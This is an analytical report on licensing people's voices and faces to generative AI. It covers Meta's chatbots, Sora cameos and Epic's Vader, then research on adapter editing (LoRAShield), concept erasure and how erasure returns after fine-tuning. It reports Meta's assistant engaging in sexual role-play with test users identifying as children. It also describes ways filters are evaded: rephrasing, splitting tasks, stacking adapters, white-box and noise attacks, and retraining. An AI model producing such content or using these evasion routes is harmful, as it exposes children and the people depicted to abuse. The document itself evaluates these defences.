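The Wall Street Journal reported on 26 April 2025 that Meta had assured the celebrities it would keep their voices out of sexual conversations. The newspaper held hundreds of test conversations with Meta's chatbots over several months and found that the assistant would engage in sexual role-play in the celebrities' voices, even with test users who identified themselves as children.

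A month later, the offices of 28 state attorneys general wrote to Meta about the findings in a letter published by the South Carolina Attorney General (2025). The letter includes no new tests, so it doesn't corroborate the newspaper's results. According to its summary, several characters made by Meta and the vast majority of the user-made ones took part in sexual scenarios with adults. Meta had approved those user-made characters and was recommending them as popular.

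The summary also gives a likely reason. Meta had reportedly relaxed the assistant's limits to permit explicit content in romantic role-play, despite its own staff's warnings about the consequences for children. Managers wanted the assistant to be less boring. A rule like this covers what the language model may write, and a voice attached to the assistant speaks that text unless somebody makes an exception for that voice. The celebrities had received an assurance about their voices, but what those voices said depended on a general policy that Meta could change without asking them.

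Meta dismissed the newspaper's testing as manufactured and hypothetical. It estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of the replies its chatbots gave to users under 18 over 30 days. But after the newspaper shared its findings, Meta blocked accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with the main assistant and sharply restricted explicit audio in the celebrities' voices.

Meta's point about the testing is fair, since reporters who look for failures will find more than ordinary users do. But 0.02% of a million replies is 200, and the assurance to the actors, as reported, did not mention a rate. The figure also covers all of the chatbots' replies to minors, so it does not show how often sexual content came in a celebrity's voice, or how often adults obtained it.

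The restriction on the celebrities' voices suggests that Meta could have honored its assurance better from the start. Meta can always tell which voice a user has selected, so it can apply stricter rules to a licensed voice than to an anonymous one. A licensor could ask for these stricter rules in the contract, and for notice before the host relaxes any rule that affects the voice.

### Lending a face on Sora

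OpenAI's video app Sora gave the licensor more control than the other two services did. It launched at the end of September 2025 and let users generate short videos from written descriptions. Users could also record a short video of themselves, called a cameo, and share it so that others could generate videos with their likeness, as MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) explains. OpenAI renamed cameos "characters" after losing a legal challenge from the company Cameo, according to iAfrica.

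OpenAI promised in *Launching Sora responsibly*, published with the app, that only the owner of a cameo would decide who could use it and that the owner could withdraw access at any time. Owners could also see every video that included their cameo, including other users' unpublished drafts, and delete or report it. In early October, OpenAI let owners add written restrictions, such as a ban on using their likeness in political commentary.

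These settings amounted to a small licence that a person could write without a lawyer. Software can precisely enforce the choice of who may use a likeness, because it only has to check an account against a list. But a model has to interpret a restriction on political commentary, which is the same weakness that Epic's instructions to Vader had.

Sora's limits on using a person's likeness depended on the account holder being the person in the recording, so it asked new users for a live recording to check. Reality Defender said it got past this check within 24 hours of Sora's launch by impersonating well-known people. The claim is plausible but deserves some caution, because the company sells deepfake detection and profits from alarm about deepfakes.

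The software treats an impostor who passes the check as the owner. The impostor then decides who may use the face, writes the restrictions and reviews the drafts. The real person may not have an account and would receive none of the information that OpenAI promised to owners.

Even the genuine owner of a cameo could get an unwelcome result. Creative Bloq's *What does OpenAI's Sora shutdown mean for the future of AI video?* says the app had few controls at first, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed to be surprised that people objected when their cameos said offensive things. At launch, owners could choose to let everyone use their cameo, but they had much less say over what those users made it do. Written restrictions arrived days later.

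Sora also generated videos of people who had never recorded a cameo. CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* reports that OpenAI temporarily blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after users made what the company called "disrespectful depictions" of him. The model had presumably learned King's appearance from its training data, so OpenAI had no cameo permissions to check. It had to recognise and refuse attempts to depict him, or else use concept erasure to remove his likeness from the model.

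Sora no longer runs. OpenAI announced its closure on 24 March 2026, less than six months after the app's launch. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the company ended the app and website on 26 April and set 24 September as the end date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed the decision to a shortage of computing power and a wish to focus on fewer products.

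Sora's closure ended all of a cameo owner's permissions at once, including any they might have wanted to keep. A licensee that depends on a hosted likeness can lose it for reasons unrelated to the licence. Creative Bloq reports that the closure also cancelled a billion-dollar deal to bring user-prompted videos to Disney's streaming service.

### Why the restrictions fail in similar ways

In *Illusions of Control*, a legal analysis of companies that sell digital replicas to ordinary consumers, Makena Binker Cosen (2026) writes that these services' safeguards usually act on prompts and outputs and leave the trained replica unchanged. The replica therefore keeps its full abilities, and the provider tries to block some uses of them. The article reports no tests, but the failures at Epic and Meta closely fit its description.

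Users adapt by rephrasing a request, splitting a task into stages, combining several tools or moving part of the work to another platform. Fortnite players rephrased their requests to Vader, and a provider can respond to that with a better filter. Splitting a task is harder to counter because every stage may be harmless. Someone could generate permitted sentences in a licensed voice and rearrange the words in ordinary audio software, and the provider would never see the result. Paul Lehrman had asked Lovo's employee to rule out much the same thing.

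Filters also block legitimate work when they misclassify its purpose, as might happen with the stump speech in the audiobook thriller. Binker Cosen notes that some platforms offer human review or a broader licence in such cases, while others rely almost entirely on automatic decisions. At the avatar company Synthesia, the rules on what avatars may talk about, including legal advice and news, depend partly on the customer's subscription plan. A paying customer can therefore be allowed more topics than a free one, so a licensor would need to know the licensee's plan.

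### What a host can log, patch and withdraw

A host can record what people ask for and what they receive, but nobody can do this for a file running on a stranger's computer. Meta needed such records to estimate how often its chatbots produced sexual content, and Sora needed them to let likeness owners look through other people's drafts. Lehrman had to rely on luck to discover misuse, but a licensor with good logs could find it by checking them.

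Epic deliberately kept much less. It did not store players' audio or transcripts of it, according to The Walt Disney Company. The news report *Fortnite players can speak with Darth Vader* adds that Epic could read a transcript of Vader's replies when a player reported them. Epic had good reasons not to record players' conversations, since many of the players were children. But players who trick Vader into saying a slur are unlikely to report him, and Epic learned of the best-known failures from clips that players posted on X.

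Storing Vader's replies without the players' speech might have been a reasonable compromise. The licensor mostly needs to know what the licensed voice said, and Vader's replies usually reveal less about a child than the child's own words. They could still reveal something, because he often repeated or answered personal remarks.

Patching is the clearest benefit of hosting. Epic's fixes took effect within hours and covered every player, including those who would have preferred the old version. If Epic had released the language model, the filters and Jones's voice as files, players could have ignored the update or removed the filters on the first day. Prompt attacks also work on released models altered to refuse certain content, and the developer cannot repair copies people have already downloaded.

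A host can patch a replica quickly only if it wants to. Epic had a children's game, a famous partner and an embarrassing clip to worry about, and it changed Vader the same morning. Meta changed its rules only after a newspaper had spent months testing them. Lovo could have withdrawn its two clones as quickly as Epic acted, but allegedly left them available.

Withdrawal is also often incomplete. According to Binker Cosen, deletion usually covers only the replica attached to the user's account, though it sometimes includes the recordings used to make it. It is often unclear whether the person's data was also used to train other models. Some platforms let people keep their replica while withdrawing permission for wider training, but others make them accept both or leave.

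People outside the company can hardly check any of this. Binker Cosen calls revocable consent a promise whose credibility depends on how the platform is run, since users cannot inspect the weights and can usually get internal records through a court only after their case survives an early motion to dismiss. OpenAI has promised to permanently delete all data associated with people's use of Sora after any final export period ends. A former cameo owner has to trust that promise, much as the actor in a commercial has to rely on the producer's certificate of deletion.

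Hosting makes it difficult to pass a replica on. Binker Cosen observes that most consumer replicas cannot move from one platform to another, although users can export the audio, images and video they generate. This helps a licensor who has forbidden transfer, but it does not prevent a user from rebuilding the replica from exported output. ElevenLabs asks for only 10 to 30 seconds of audio to clone a voice, and a user may be able to export that much in a single session.

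Patching or withdrawing a replica also does not affect material that users have already exported. Epic could stop Vader from repeating the slur in the game, but it could not delete the copies of the clip that people had already saved.

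## LoRAShield: editing a shared adapter to block chosen content

Once someone has downloaded a face adapter, any restriction on it has to be in the file itself. *LoRAShield* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to put one there. The owner of a finished adapter names content it should not produce, such as nudity, and a model-sharing platform edits the weights before anyone can download them. No other published method comes as close to writing an owner's restrictions into a likeness adapter.

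LoRAShield edits the adapter rather than the base model. Most earlier work on concept erasure changed the base model, which does little for a licensor because a user can run the downloaded adapter with an unedited base model.

Chen and colleagues assume that the platform is honest but lacks the owner's photographs, so the edit has to work from the adapter file alone. They also assume that an attacker can download the edited adapter and do anything with it, but has neither the photographs nor an unedited copy. The assumption about the unedited copy often fails in a licensing deal, because the studio that trained the adapter would normally hold the original. A licensor would want the studio to make the edit and delete the original before passing the file to anyone.

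### Making one word act like another

An image generator turns each word of a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word's meaning. The embedding influences the picture through the generator's cross-attention layers. In each layer, one set of weights turns the embedding into a key, which determines how strongly the word affects each part of the picture, and another set turns it into a value, which determines what the word contributes. Two words with the same keys and values in every layer would have the same effect on the picture.

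LoRAShield tries to bring this about for a forbidden word and a harmless one. Let W₀ be a cross-attention matrix in the base model and ΔW the adapter's original correction to it, which is the product BA. The platform looks for an edited correction, ΔŴ. If c_t is the embedding of the forbidden word and c that of the harmless one, the first loss is

L_align = E‖c_t(W₀ + αΔŴ) − c(W₀ + αΔW)‖²

The first term is the layer's output for the forbidden word after the edit, and the second is its output for the harmless word before the edit. The double bars denote the distance between them. E is an average over several sentences, which the platform needs because a word's embedding depends on the words around it.

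This loss alone could ruin the adapter, since nothing in it protects any other word. Chen and colleagues therefore add a penalty, L_pre, for changes to the adapter's other behaviour, and the platform minimises

L_all = L_align + ηL_pre

where η sets how much preservation counts.

The edit so far covers only the wordings that the platform gave it, and two additions widen the block. Chen and colleagues want it to hold for every embedding within a small distance of c_t, but searching that whole region for the worst case is slow. They search for the worst small change δ to the weights instead:

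minimise over ΔŴ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ τ of E‖c_t(W₀ + αΔŴ + δ) − c(W₀ + αΔW)‖²

Shifting the weights instead of the embeddings is reasonable because the layer multiplies the two, so a small shift in either can have the same effect on the result. At each step the platform shifts the weights in the direction that weakens the block most, keeping the shift small with the limit τ, and then calculates its correction from the shifted weights.

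The other addition uses a language model to supply five synonyms for the forbidden word and five antonyms as harmless counterparts. If a word has no natural antonym, the platform uses a neutral embedding.

The last step restores the adapter's original format so that the edited file loads like any other adapter. During the edit, the platform changes ΔŴ as a full matrix because training the two thin matrices B and A directly is less stable. The edited matrix may have a rank higher than the adapter's original rank r, so the platform uses singular value decomposition to split it into rank-1 pieces and keeps the r largest. For an embedding of length 1, the resulting error is at most the size of the largest piece dropped.

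### A worked example: blocking "drunk"

Suppose an actor does not want her face adapter to show her drunk. For simplicity, let each wording have an embedding of three numbers, which the layer turns into two numbers, one for signs of drunkenness and one for signs of sobriety. With α = 1, the matrix W₀ + ΔW has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.9, 0.1) before the edit.

The embedding of "drunk" is (1, 0, 0), which picks out the first row of the matrix and gives (1, 0). The embedding of "sober" is (0, 1, 0), which gives (0, 1). L_align starts at 2, the squared distance between these results. The platform can reduce it to 0 by changing the first row to (0, 1). That change is the column (1, 0, 0) times the row (−1, 1), a rank-1 correction of the kind an adapter stores.

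| Wording | Embedding | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "drunk" | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| "tipsy" | (0.9, 0, 0.1) | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.09, 0.91) |
| "sober" | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| "slumped under a bar table at closing time" | (0, 0, 1) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) |

The loss did not include "tipsy", but the edit redirects most of its embedding because it lies very close to that of "drunk". The phrase about the bar table produces an actor almost as drunk as before. Its embedding is zero in the first position, so changing the first row cannot affect it. Worst-case shifts don't help with this phrase either, because they cover only a small region around "drunk".

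A language model might suggest the phrase, though it is not really a synonym. The platform could then change the third row as well. But every extension of the block carries some risk of damaging acceptable images. In a real generator, the same direction would also represent innocent meanings, such as pubs and tiredness, so the edit could spoil a respectable picture of the actor behind a bar.

Chen and colleagues concede that synonyms do not always have neighbouring embeddings and that this varies with the text encoder, the part of the generator that computes embeddings. An earlier system, *THEMIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea of how much this matters. It restricts a smaller kind of add-on, which teaches the generator one new word for a person or object without changing the generator's weights. The add-on's creator trains the new word so that combining it with a censored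 word produces an unrelated picture, such as a red teapot.

Human reviewers judged that this protection worked for 95% to 100% of prompts with censored words. Ordinary add-ons without the protection produced images that failed to match such prompts 2% to 47% of the time. Wu and colleagues found that protection was weaker for uncensored synonyms whose embeddings were farther from the censored word's, and they advise listing as many synonyms as possible. They also found that a single new word can hold only a limited list of censored words. An adapter has far more capacity, and its owner can choose the restrictions after training, whereas THEMIS requires the creator to choose them beforehand.

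### Results on style adapters

Chen and colleagues tested LoRAShield with three base models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly released image generator, and two of its popular variants, DreamShaper and Realistic Vision. They used four adapters, two that reproduced styles (3D rendering and pixel art) and two that reproduced subjects (Donald Trump and a cat). For each combination, they generated 500 images from 50 prompts.

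LoRAShield blocked "nude" in the style adapters and ran an automatic nudity detector on the images. The scores below appear to be the share of images the detector flagged.

| Base model | 3D style, before and after | Pixel art, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.67, 0.09 | 0.28, 0.06 |
| DreamShaper | 0.63, 0.02 | 0.55, 0.09 |
| Realistic Vision | 0.74, 0.13 | 0.59, 0.09 |

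These are large reductions. If the scores are shares of images flagged, 0.13 still means 65 out of 500, but Chen and colleagues looked at them and found that many contained no nudity.

Each edit took about 14 seconds and used 0.23 gigabytes of graphics memory. *LoRAShield* reports that erasing a concept from a whole base model takes from about six minutes to more than eight hours, depending on the method. The edits are fast enough that cost is not a good reason for a platform to refuse to make them, even with the large number of adapters platforms receive. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Customization under Fire*, cite a figure of 868,069 adapters trained in a month on Civitai, a large site for sharing image models. At 14 seconds each, editing them all would take about 141 days of computing, so five data-centre chips could keep up even if each made one edit at a time.

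How much the two widening steps contribute is less clear. On the 3D style with DreamShaper, the basic loss without either step brought the nudity score down to 0.02, and adding one or both steps brought it to 0.00. But the full method scored 0.02 in the main test of the same adapter and base model, so a 0.02 difference is weak evidence that the steps help. They may well help against unusual wordings, but the basic loss left too little nudity for this test to show much improvement.

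### What the portrait tests leave open

The evidence is much weaker for faces, which are what a licensor cares about. Of the two adapters that Chen and colleagues call portraits, one depicts a cat and the other was trained on images of Trump that an existing adapter had generated. They also blocked a different word in these two, "bloody", and had no detector for blood as they did for nudity.

Chen and colleagues relied instead on CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. For the Trump adapter, the score for the forbidden concept fell from 14.08 to 12.70 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 14.34 to 11.34 on DreamShaper and from 14.81 to 12.40 on Realistic Vision. They say that CLIP scores may be insufficient because the scores respond weakly to a change in one part of a picture. This is a fair explanation for the modest drops, but it also makes the scores poor evidence that the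 blood has gone.

The portrait adapters' scores for "bloody" were also low before editing, at about 14, which is within the range of 12.93 to 16.55 that the style adapters scored for "nude" after editing. Scores for different words are not strictly comparable, but the unedited portrait adapters may not have produced much blood in the first place.

Chen and colleagues also didn't measure whether the face still looks like the person, which is the most obvious test of a likeness adapter. They did check that pictures still matched harmless prompts, and the CLIP scores for these hardly changed. They also compared the edited adapter's pictures with the original's. By one measure of visual difference, the edit changed the Trump pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 0.29, whereas generating a new batch from different random starting points changed them by 0.67.

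This suggests a light edit. But new batches from the same adapter show the same face in different scenes, and an edit could alter that face without changing the scene. People notice small errors in a face that may barely affect a general measure of visual difference, so a face-recognition score would have been a better test.

Trump is also an awkward subject, because Stable Diffusion was presumably trained on many pictures of him and may be able to draw him without an adapter. A user who wanted a forbidden picture could then leave out the edited adapter. An unknown actor would benefit more from the edit, since the adapter would be the only source of her face.

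Chen and colleagues tested LoRAShield on a real celebrity adapter from Civitai. They report that the unedited adapter produced explicit images and the edited one, given the same prompt, did not. This case is the closest to a licensor's problem, but they give only example images and no success rate.

### Prompts written for other models

Chen and colleagues again used the 3D style adapter on DreamShaper to test prompt attacks. They took adversarial prompts from existing collections, including 200 that a search program had optimised and 931 that users had typed into an image-generation site. The edited adapter produced far less nudity than the unedited one.

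The results are useful because many people who misuse an adapter will only copy prompts from the internet. But the people who wrote the test prompts were trying to get past other models and their filters. LoRAShield's threat model describes a skilled attacker who has the edited file and adapts to the defence. Such an attacker could test wordings against that file until one worked. The actor's bar-table phrase is the kind of wording they would look for, and no fixed collection of prompts can show how many others would work.

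Wu and colleagues went somewhat further with THEMIS, adapting one automated attack to their own setting. The attack got censored content out of the generator, but the pictures no longer showed the protected subject. If the same held for faces, it would be a good result for a licensor, who mainly wants to avoid forbidden pictures of one particular person. LoRAShield's attack tests cannot show whether it does, because the adapter they used depicts no specific person.

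How well the edit works also depends on α, the strength at which the user applies the adapter. Nudity stayed low when α was 0.4 or higher. Chen and colleagues accept that lower strengths may weaken the protection, but point out that they also weaken the adapter's intended effect. This is probably right for an unknown person's face, though nobody has measured at what strength the face stops being recognisable.

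### Adding a second adapter

When adapters are combined, their corrections add up, so a second adapter is the easiest way to interfere with a restriction. In the example above, the edit added (−1, 1) to the first row. If a second adapter, even one that contains nothing about the actor, adds (1, −1) to the same row, the two cancel and "drunk" works again.

Chen and colleagues combined the 3D style adapter with five popular adapters from Civitai at full strength, and the edited version's nudity score never rose above 0.08. But four of the five were a weak test of the restriction, because they reduced nudity even in the unedited version. That version scored 0.63 on its own. Its score fell to 0.22 in the test with an adapter for painted backgrounds, to 0.10 with one for traditional Chinese dress, and to 0.06 with one for a pose and one for a celebrity's face. It is unclear whether the adapters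 were tested separately or added one after another.

The fifth adapter adjusts how much clothing a figure wears. It raised the score to 0.70 without the edit, and from 0.02 to 0.08 with it. LoRAShield therefore withstood the one adapter that worked against the edit. However, its maker built that adapter for general use, and Chen and colleagues did not test one trained to undo the edit.

Combining adapters can damage a likeness, which might discourage some attackers. *LILAC* (2026), which presents a method for putting several people into one picture, reports a face similarity of 0.36 when the adapters' weights were merged and 0.50 when the same adapters were applied layer by layer. So part of the damage comes from how the adapters are combined, and a user can choose a better method. Combining one face adapter with one adapter for unwanted content may also cause less interference than combining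 several face adapters.

A platform cannot rule out an attack by checking each adapter separately, because the attack in *LoRango* (2026) used pairs of adapters that behaved normally alone and changed the picture only when a user loaded both.

Another approach is to make the adapter fail whenever someone merges it. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, use the fact that merging often changes an adapter's strength. Averaging two adapters, for example, halves both. If L(s) is the adapter's error at strength s, training minimises

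L(1) − λE[w(s)L(s)]

where the average runs over strengths other than 1, w(s) sets how much each of them counts, and λ sets the importance of the second term. The minus sign rewards the adapter for working badly at any strength except the intended one.

They tested this on image classifiers. The protected adapters averaged 88.1% accuracy on their own, the same as ordinary ones. When they merged one adapter with seven unprotected ones by a simple weighted sum, accuracy on that adapter's task averaged 48.3% if the adapter was ordinary and 23.1% if it was protected. The base classifier scored 42.5% with no adapter. The protection held up even though the person merging could search for the best strength. Further training of the merged model raised accuracy only to 45.5%, compared with 56.9% without protection.

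This would suit the part of a licence that forbids combining the adapter with others, whereas LoRAShield addresses the part that restricts content. But Jang and colleagues did not test image generators, and a classifier's wrong answers are easier to recognise as failures than slight flaws in a portrait. The method would also hinder honest users. Adapters on Civitai come with recommended strengths, and users adjust them for better pictures. A licensee who lowered the strength of an actor's adapter to 0.8 to suit the lighting might get unusable images.

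### Other base models and further training

Chen and colleagues left two attacks out of their threat model. One is running the edited adapter on a different base model. They argue that an attacker wants convincing pictures, and that an adapter gives worse and less predictable results on a base model it wasn't trained for. They cite Civitai's warning to users about incompatible combinations.

The argument is good for base models with different architectures, where the adapter may not load at all. It is much weaker for closely related models, such as the many variants of Stable Diffusion 1.5. *Customization under Fire*, which has the same first author as LoRAShield, describes users as frequently applying adapters to a wide variety of base models. In its tests, hidden behaviours planted in adapters worked nearly 100% of the time after such a switch. Those behaviours were trained to survive it,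 so a LoRAShield edit might do worse. But if users routinely switch base models, the loss of quality evidently doesn't deter them.

The first loss shows how switching to a new base model would affect the block. If the edit is perfect, the forbidden word gives exactly the same result as the harmless word on the original base model. On a new base model whose matrix is W₀ + D, the two results differ by (c_t − c)D. The block still works if both base models treat the two words alike, but it weakens if somebody has trained the new one to respond strongly to the forbidden word, as one would expect of a variant made for explicit images. Chen and colleagues tested three base models but did not report editing an adapter for one and running it on another.

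The other omitted attack is further training of the edited adapter on forbidden material. Chen and colleagues argue that this forces a trade-off, because the training would also damage the adapter's intended function. An attacker who restored its ability to generate nudity, for example, would lose the person's likeness.

LoRAShield's own results are evidence against this, though it could be true, since an adapter is small and its weights serve several purposes at once. In ten steps, LoRAShield changed the adapter's response to one word and, by Chen and colleagues' own measures, left the rest largely intact. There is no obvious reason why a change in the opposite direction should be much more destructive. In the example with the drunk actor, restoring the first row leaves the other two unchanged.

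The THEMIS experiments are the closest thing to a test. Wu and colleagues trained a protected word further on harmless pictures generated with it, and the protection hardly changed. They also trained the base model on explicit images, and the protection still worked 96% of the time, compared with 1% for an unprotected word. They attribute this to the text encoder, which the training barely altered.

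Neither result carries over easily to LoRAShield. Training on harmless pictures is unlikely to disturb a restriction, and Wu and colleagues say that the errors to correct were already small. In the second test, the protected word stayed fixed while the base model changed. But an attacker with an edited adapter can train the weights that contain the block, on pictures of the blocked content.

To support their claim, Chen and colleagues would need adapters of several real people who had consented to the test, including some whom the base model doesn't already know. They could train each edited adapter further in stages and measure, after each one, how often the forbidden content appears and how well a face-recognition system matches the generated face to the real person. Their claim would hold if the face became unrecognisable before the forbidden content returned. Whoever does the further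 training should be free to try to preserve the face, as a real attacker would.

Giving unedited adapters the same training would show how much extra work the edit causes. That extra work might justify using the edit even if it eventually fails. The same two measurements would answer the question about base models. They would not cover an attacker who trains a new adapter on harmless pictures generated by the edited one, because the new adapter would never have contained the edit.

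## Concept erasure and its return after fine-tuning

Editing an adapter, as LoRAShield does, has no effect on a face that the base model learned from its own training data, as Sora presumably learned Martin Luther King Jr.'s. A licensee may also have trained a complete model, rather than a separate adapter, on an actor's footage. The actor may want that model to block only one use, such as nudity, during the licence, but she wants it to stop generating her likeness altogether when the licence ends.

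Concept erasure fits the first request better than the second. In the experiments described here, researchers erased either a person or a kind of content, but never a kind of content for only one person. Erasing nudity from a base model removes it for every performer, which would be a problem for a studio whose other performers have agreed to it.

### How a model loses a concept

An image generator like Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the current picture, and the prompt influences that prediction. Subtracting the prediction for an empty prompt from the prediction for the actor's name gives the direction in which her name pushes the picture.

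Erasure by negative guidance trains the model to push the other way. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a 2023 method that later researchers use as a standard comparison, works like this. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, use the same principle, with a training target of the form

ε* = ε₀(z, t, ∅) − λ[ε₀(z, t, c) − ε₀(z, t, ∅)]

Here ε₀ is the original model's prediction, z the noisy picture, t the step, c the prompt for the concept and ∅ the empty prompt. The positive number λ sets the strength. Training then brings the edited model's prediction for c as close as possible to ε*.

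For example, suppose a prediction consists of two numbers. The original model predicts (0.5, 0.2) for the empty prompt and (0.8, 0.2) for the actor's name, so her name adds (0.3, 0). With λ = 1, the target is (0.2, 0.2), which is as far from the empty-prompt prediction as the original prediction for her name, but in the opposite direction. With λ = 0, the target would be the empty-prompt prediction, so her name would have no effect.

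*Beyond Text Prompts* warns that a single word is too narrow a choice for c, because related prompts that don't contain the word can still bring the concept back. It proposes training on random blends of several prompts instead. For an actor, those prompts might need to include her best-known character as well as her name.

Closed-form editing calculates new cross-attention matrices, which turn each word of the prompt into keys and values, instead of training them. In Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the developer lists some words to redirect and others whose results should stay the same. Because the layer only multiplies by a matrix, least squares gives an exact solution for the matrix that best fits both lists. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that UCE takes about two seconds, compared with about 40 minutes for ESD.

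TEA, short for text encoder alignment, changes the text encoder, which turns the prompt into embeddings for the image network, and leaves the image network unchanged. Farashah and colleagues write pairs of similar prompts, one with the concept and one without. They train a small second network to tell the two kinds of embedding apart while training the encoder to make them indistinguishable. A further loss keeps the embeddings of harmless prompts close to their original values. Training takes about five seconds.

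They also prove a bound on how often the concept can still appear:

R(c) ≤ R(¬c) + ½d

R(c) is the share of prompts with the concept that still produce it, and R(¬c) is the share of harmless prompts that produce it. d measures how well the best available classifier can separate the two kinds of embedding, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly). If harmless prompts show the person 1% of the time and d is 0.1, prompts naming her can show her at most 6% of the time. But this limit applies to the average over a given collection of prompts, and an attacker looks for the individual prompts that exceed it.

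Anyone with the released files can also undo the edit by restoring the original text encoder, because the image network is unchanged. Such encoders are easy to move between models. Farashah and colleagues loaded the ones they had edited for Stable Diffusion 3.5 into FLUX, another company's generator, without further training.

### Testing whether a person has gone

To test TEA on people, Farashah and colleagues erased one, five and then ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each time, they generated 250 images from prompts naming the erased people and ran GIPHY's celebrity-recognition program on the results. The program recognised the erased people in fewer than 1% of the images. With GLoCE, a method that adds a small module to the image network for each erased concept, it recognised them in 5.2% of the images when five or ten people were erased.

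This test counts an image without a face as a success. After erasure with ESD, the program found a face in 66.0% to 73.6% of the images, so part of ESD's apparent success came from failing to draw anybody. At least 96.8% of TEA's images contained a face. This difference will matter to a provider whose customers asked for a portrait, though the actor may not care about it.

The test also requires a program that already recognises the person. For an actor who isn't famous, someone would have to compare the generated faces with her photographs and decide how close a resemblance to allow.

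Farashah and colleagues also tested the models with ten celebrities erased against two white-box prompt attacks, which are harder to withstand than ordinary prompts. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's weights to search for effective wordings. The table shows how often each attack recovered an erased celebrity.

| Method | Part it changes | First attack (50 images) | Second attack (250 images) |
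|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Image network | 92% | 16% |
| UCE | Cross-attention | 76% | 8.4% |
| GLoCE | Modules added to the image network | 38% | 14% |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 6% | 0% |
| DES | Text encoder | 6% | 1.2% |
| TEA | Text encoder | 4% | 0.8% |

In the first attack, TEA leads the other two text-encoder methods by only one image, since 4% of 50 is two and 6% is three. The gap between those three methods and the rest is much too large to be explained by sampling error.

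However, both attacks work through the prompt, and every prompt passes through the edited encoder. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, instead attacked the noise from which generation starts. They tested six concepts, none of them a person. Against AdvUnlearn, the noise attack succeeded 57.5% of the time on average, compared with 25.65% for a prompt attack. The image network therefore apparently retains much of a concept after the text encoder has been edited to suppress it. The higher figure counts an attempt as successful if any of 30 images shows the concept, which is generous, though a real attacker would also keep the best of 30.

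### Damage to other people's faces

Erasing people from a model can make it worse at drawing others. Before any erasure, the recognition program correctly identified 89.8% of Farashah and colleagues' images of 100 other celebrities. The figure was 89.7% after TEA had erased one person and 82.6% after it had erased ten. A large provider might receive thousands of removal requests, far more than the ten that led to this drop.

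Erasing one concept may also interfere with erasing another. When Li, Liu and colleagues used their method, CeFlune, to erase five concepts at once, the concepts were absent from 83.9% of images on average, compared with 96.2% when they erased each one separately.

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, explain why faces suffer. A celebrity's name produces a value in each cross-attention layer, and part of that value represents features that all faces share. An earlier method, AdaVD, removes from each value v everything that lies along the target person's value t. At full strength this gives

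v′ = v − (⟨t, v⟩ / ⟨t, t⟩) t

where ⟨t, v⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose the first entry of a value stands for "a human face" and the second for what is particular to Bruce Lee. If Lee's value is (3, 1) and another actor's is (3, 0), the formula turns the other actor's value into (0.3, −0.9). Most of the face has gone, although nobody wanted to erase that actor.

Upman and colleagues' method, CARE, replaces t with a direction d that gives less weight to whatever the target shares with people who should stay:

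d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

The rows of B are the values of M retained people, I is the identity matrix, and γ sets the balance between erasing and preserving. With one retained person at (3, 0) and γ = 0.1, d points almost entirely along the second entry. The other actor's value becomes about (3.0, −0.1), nearly unchanged. Lee's value also becomes about (3.0, −0.1), so his name now produces a face that isn't his.

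Upman and colleagues measured the damage with FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. After Bruce Lee was erased, the FID for pictures of Tom Cruise was 71.20 with the MACE method, 28.54 with SPM, 13.11 with AdaVD and 5.89 with CARE. They took the figures for the earlier methods from AdaVD's evaluation and did not rerun them, so small differences would mean little, but the differences here are not small.

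In a smaller test with γ = 0.1, an image-text scoring model recognised Bruce Lee as well after the edit as before it, while γ = 0.2 removed him. Choosing retained people who resembled the target also weakened the erasure, because the method then protects some of what it should remove. An actor who looks like her famous sister might therefore be hard to erase without affecting the sister.

CARE acts while the model generates an image and leaves the weights unchanged. A hosted service can use it and can add or drop a person in about a second, but a user with the released files can run the model without it.

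### A gun returns after training on a dog

Because developers often release weights for others to train further, an erased model rarely stays as they left it. A licensee might teach the model a new product or another performer without intending to restore an erased likeness. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training undoes erasure by accident.

In one experiment, researchers used seven methods to erase the concept "gun" from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then trained each erased model for 200 steps on four pictures of a dog, using DreamBooth, a common way of teaching a model a new subject. They tested the models with ordinary prompts for guns and with adversarial ones that a program had optimised to get past the erasure. The table gives the share of prompts that produced a gun before and after the dog training.

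| Erasure method | Ordinary prompts, before and after | Adversarial prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.02, 0.24 | 0.20, 0.51 |
| UCE | 0.08, 0.10 | 0.36, 0.48 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.26, 0.30 | 0.64, 0.70 |
| SPM | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.60, 0.68 |
| Co-Erasing | 0.00, 0.14 | 0.10, 0.48 |
| ResAlign | 0.04, 0.08 | 0.36, 0.56 |
| SHACE | 0.00, 0.06 | 0.10, 0.16 |

SHACE is the paper's own method. Co-Erasing is the most instructive comparison because it looked as good as SHACE before the models were fine-tuned on dogs. At that point, ordinary prompts produced no guns from Co-Erasing, and adversarial prompts produced them at a rate of 0.10. After fine-tuning, the adversarial prompts worked almost half the time. A licensor who tested both models at delivery would have had little reason to prefer either.

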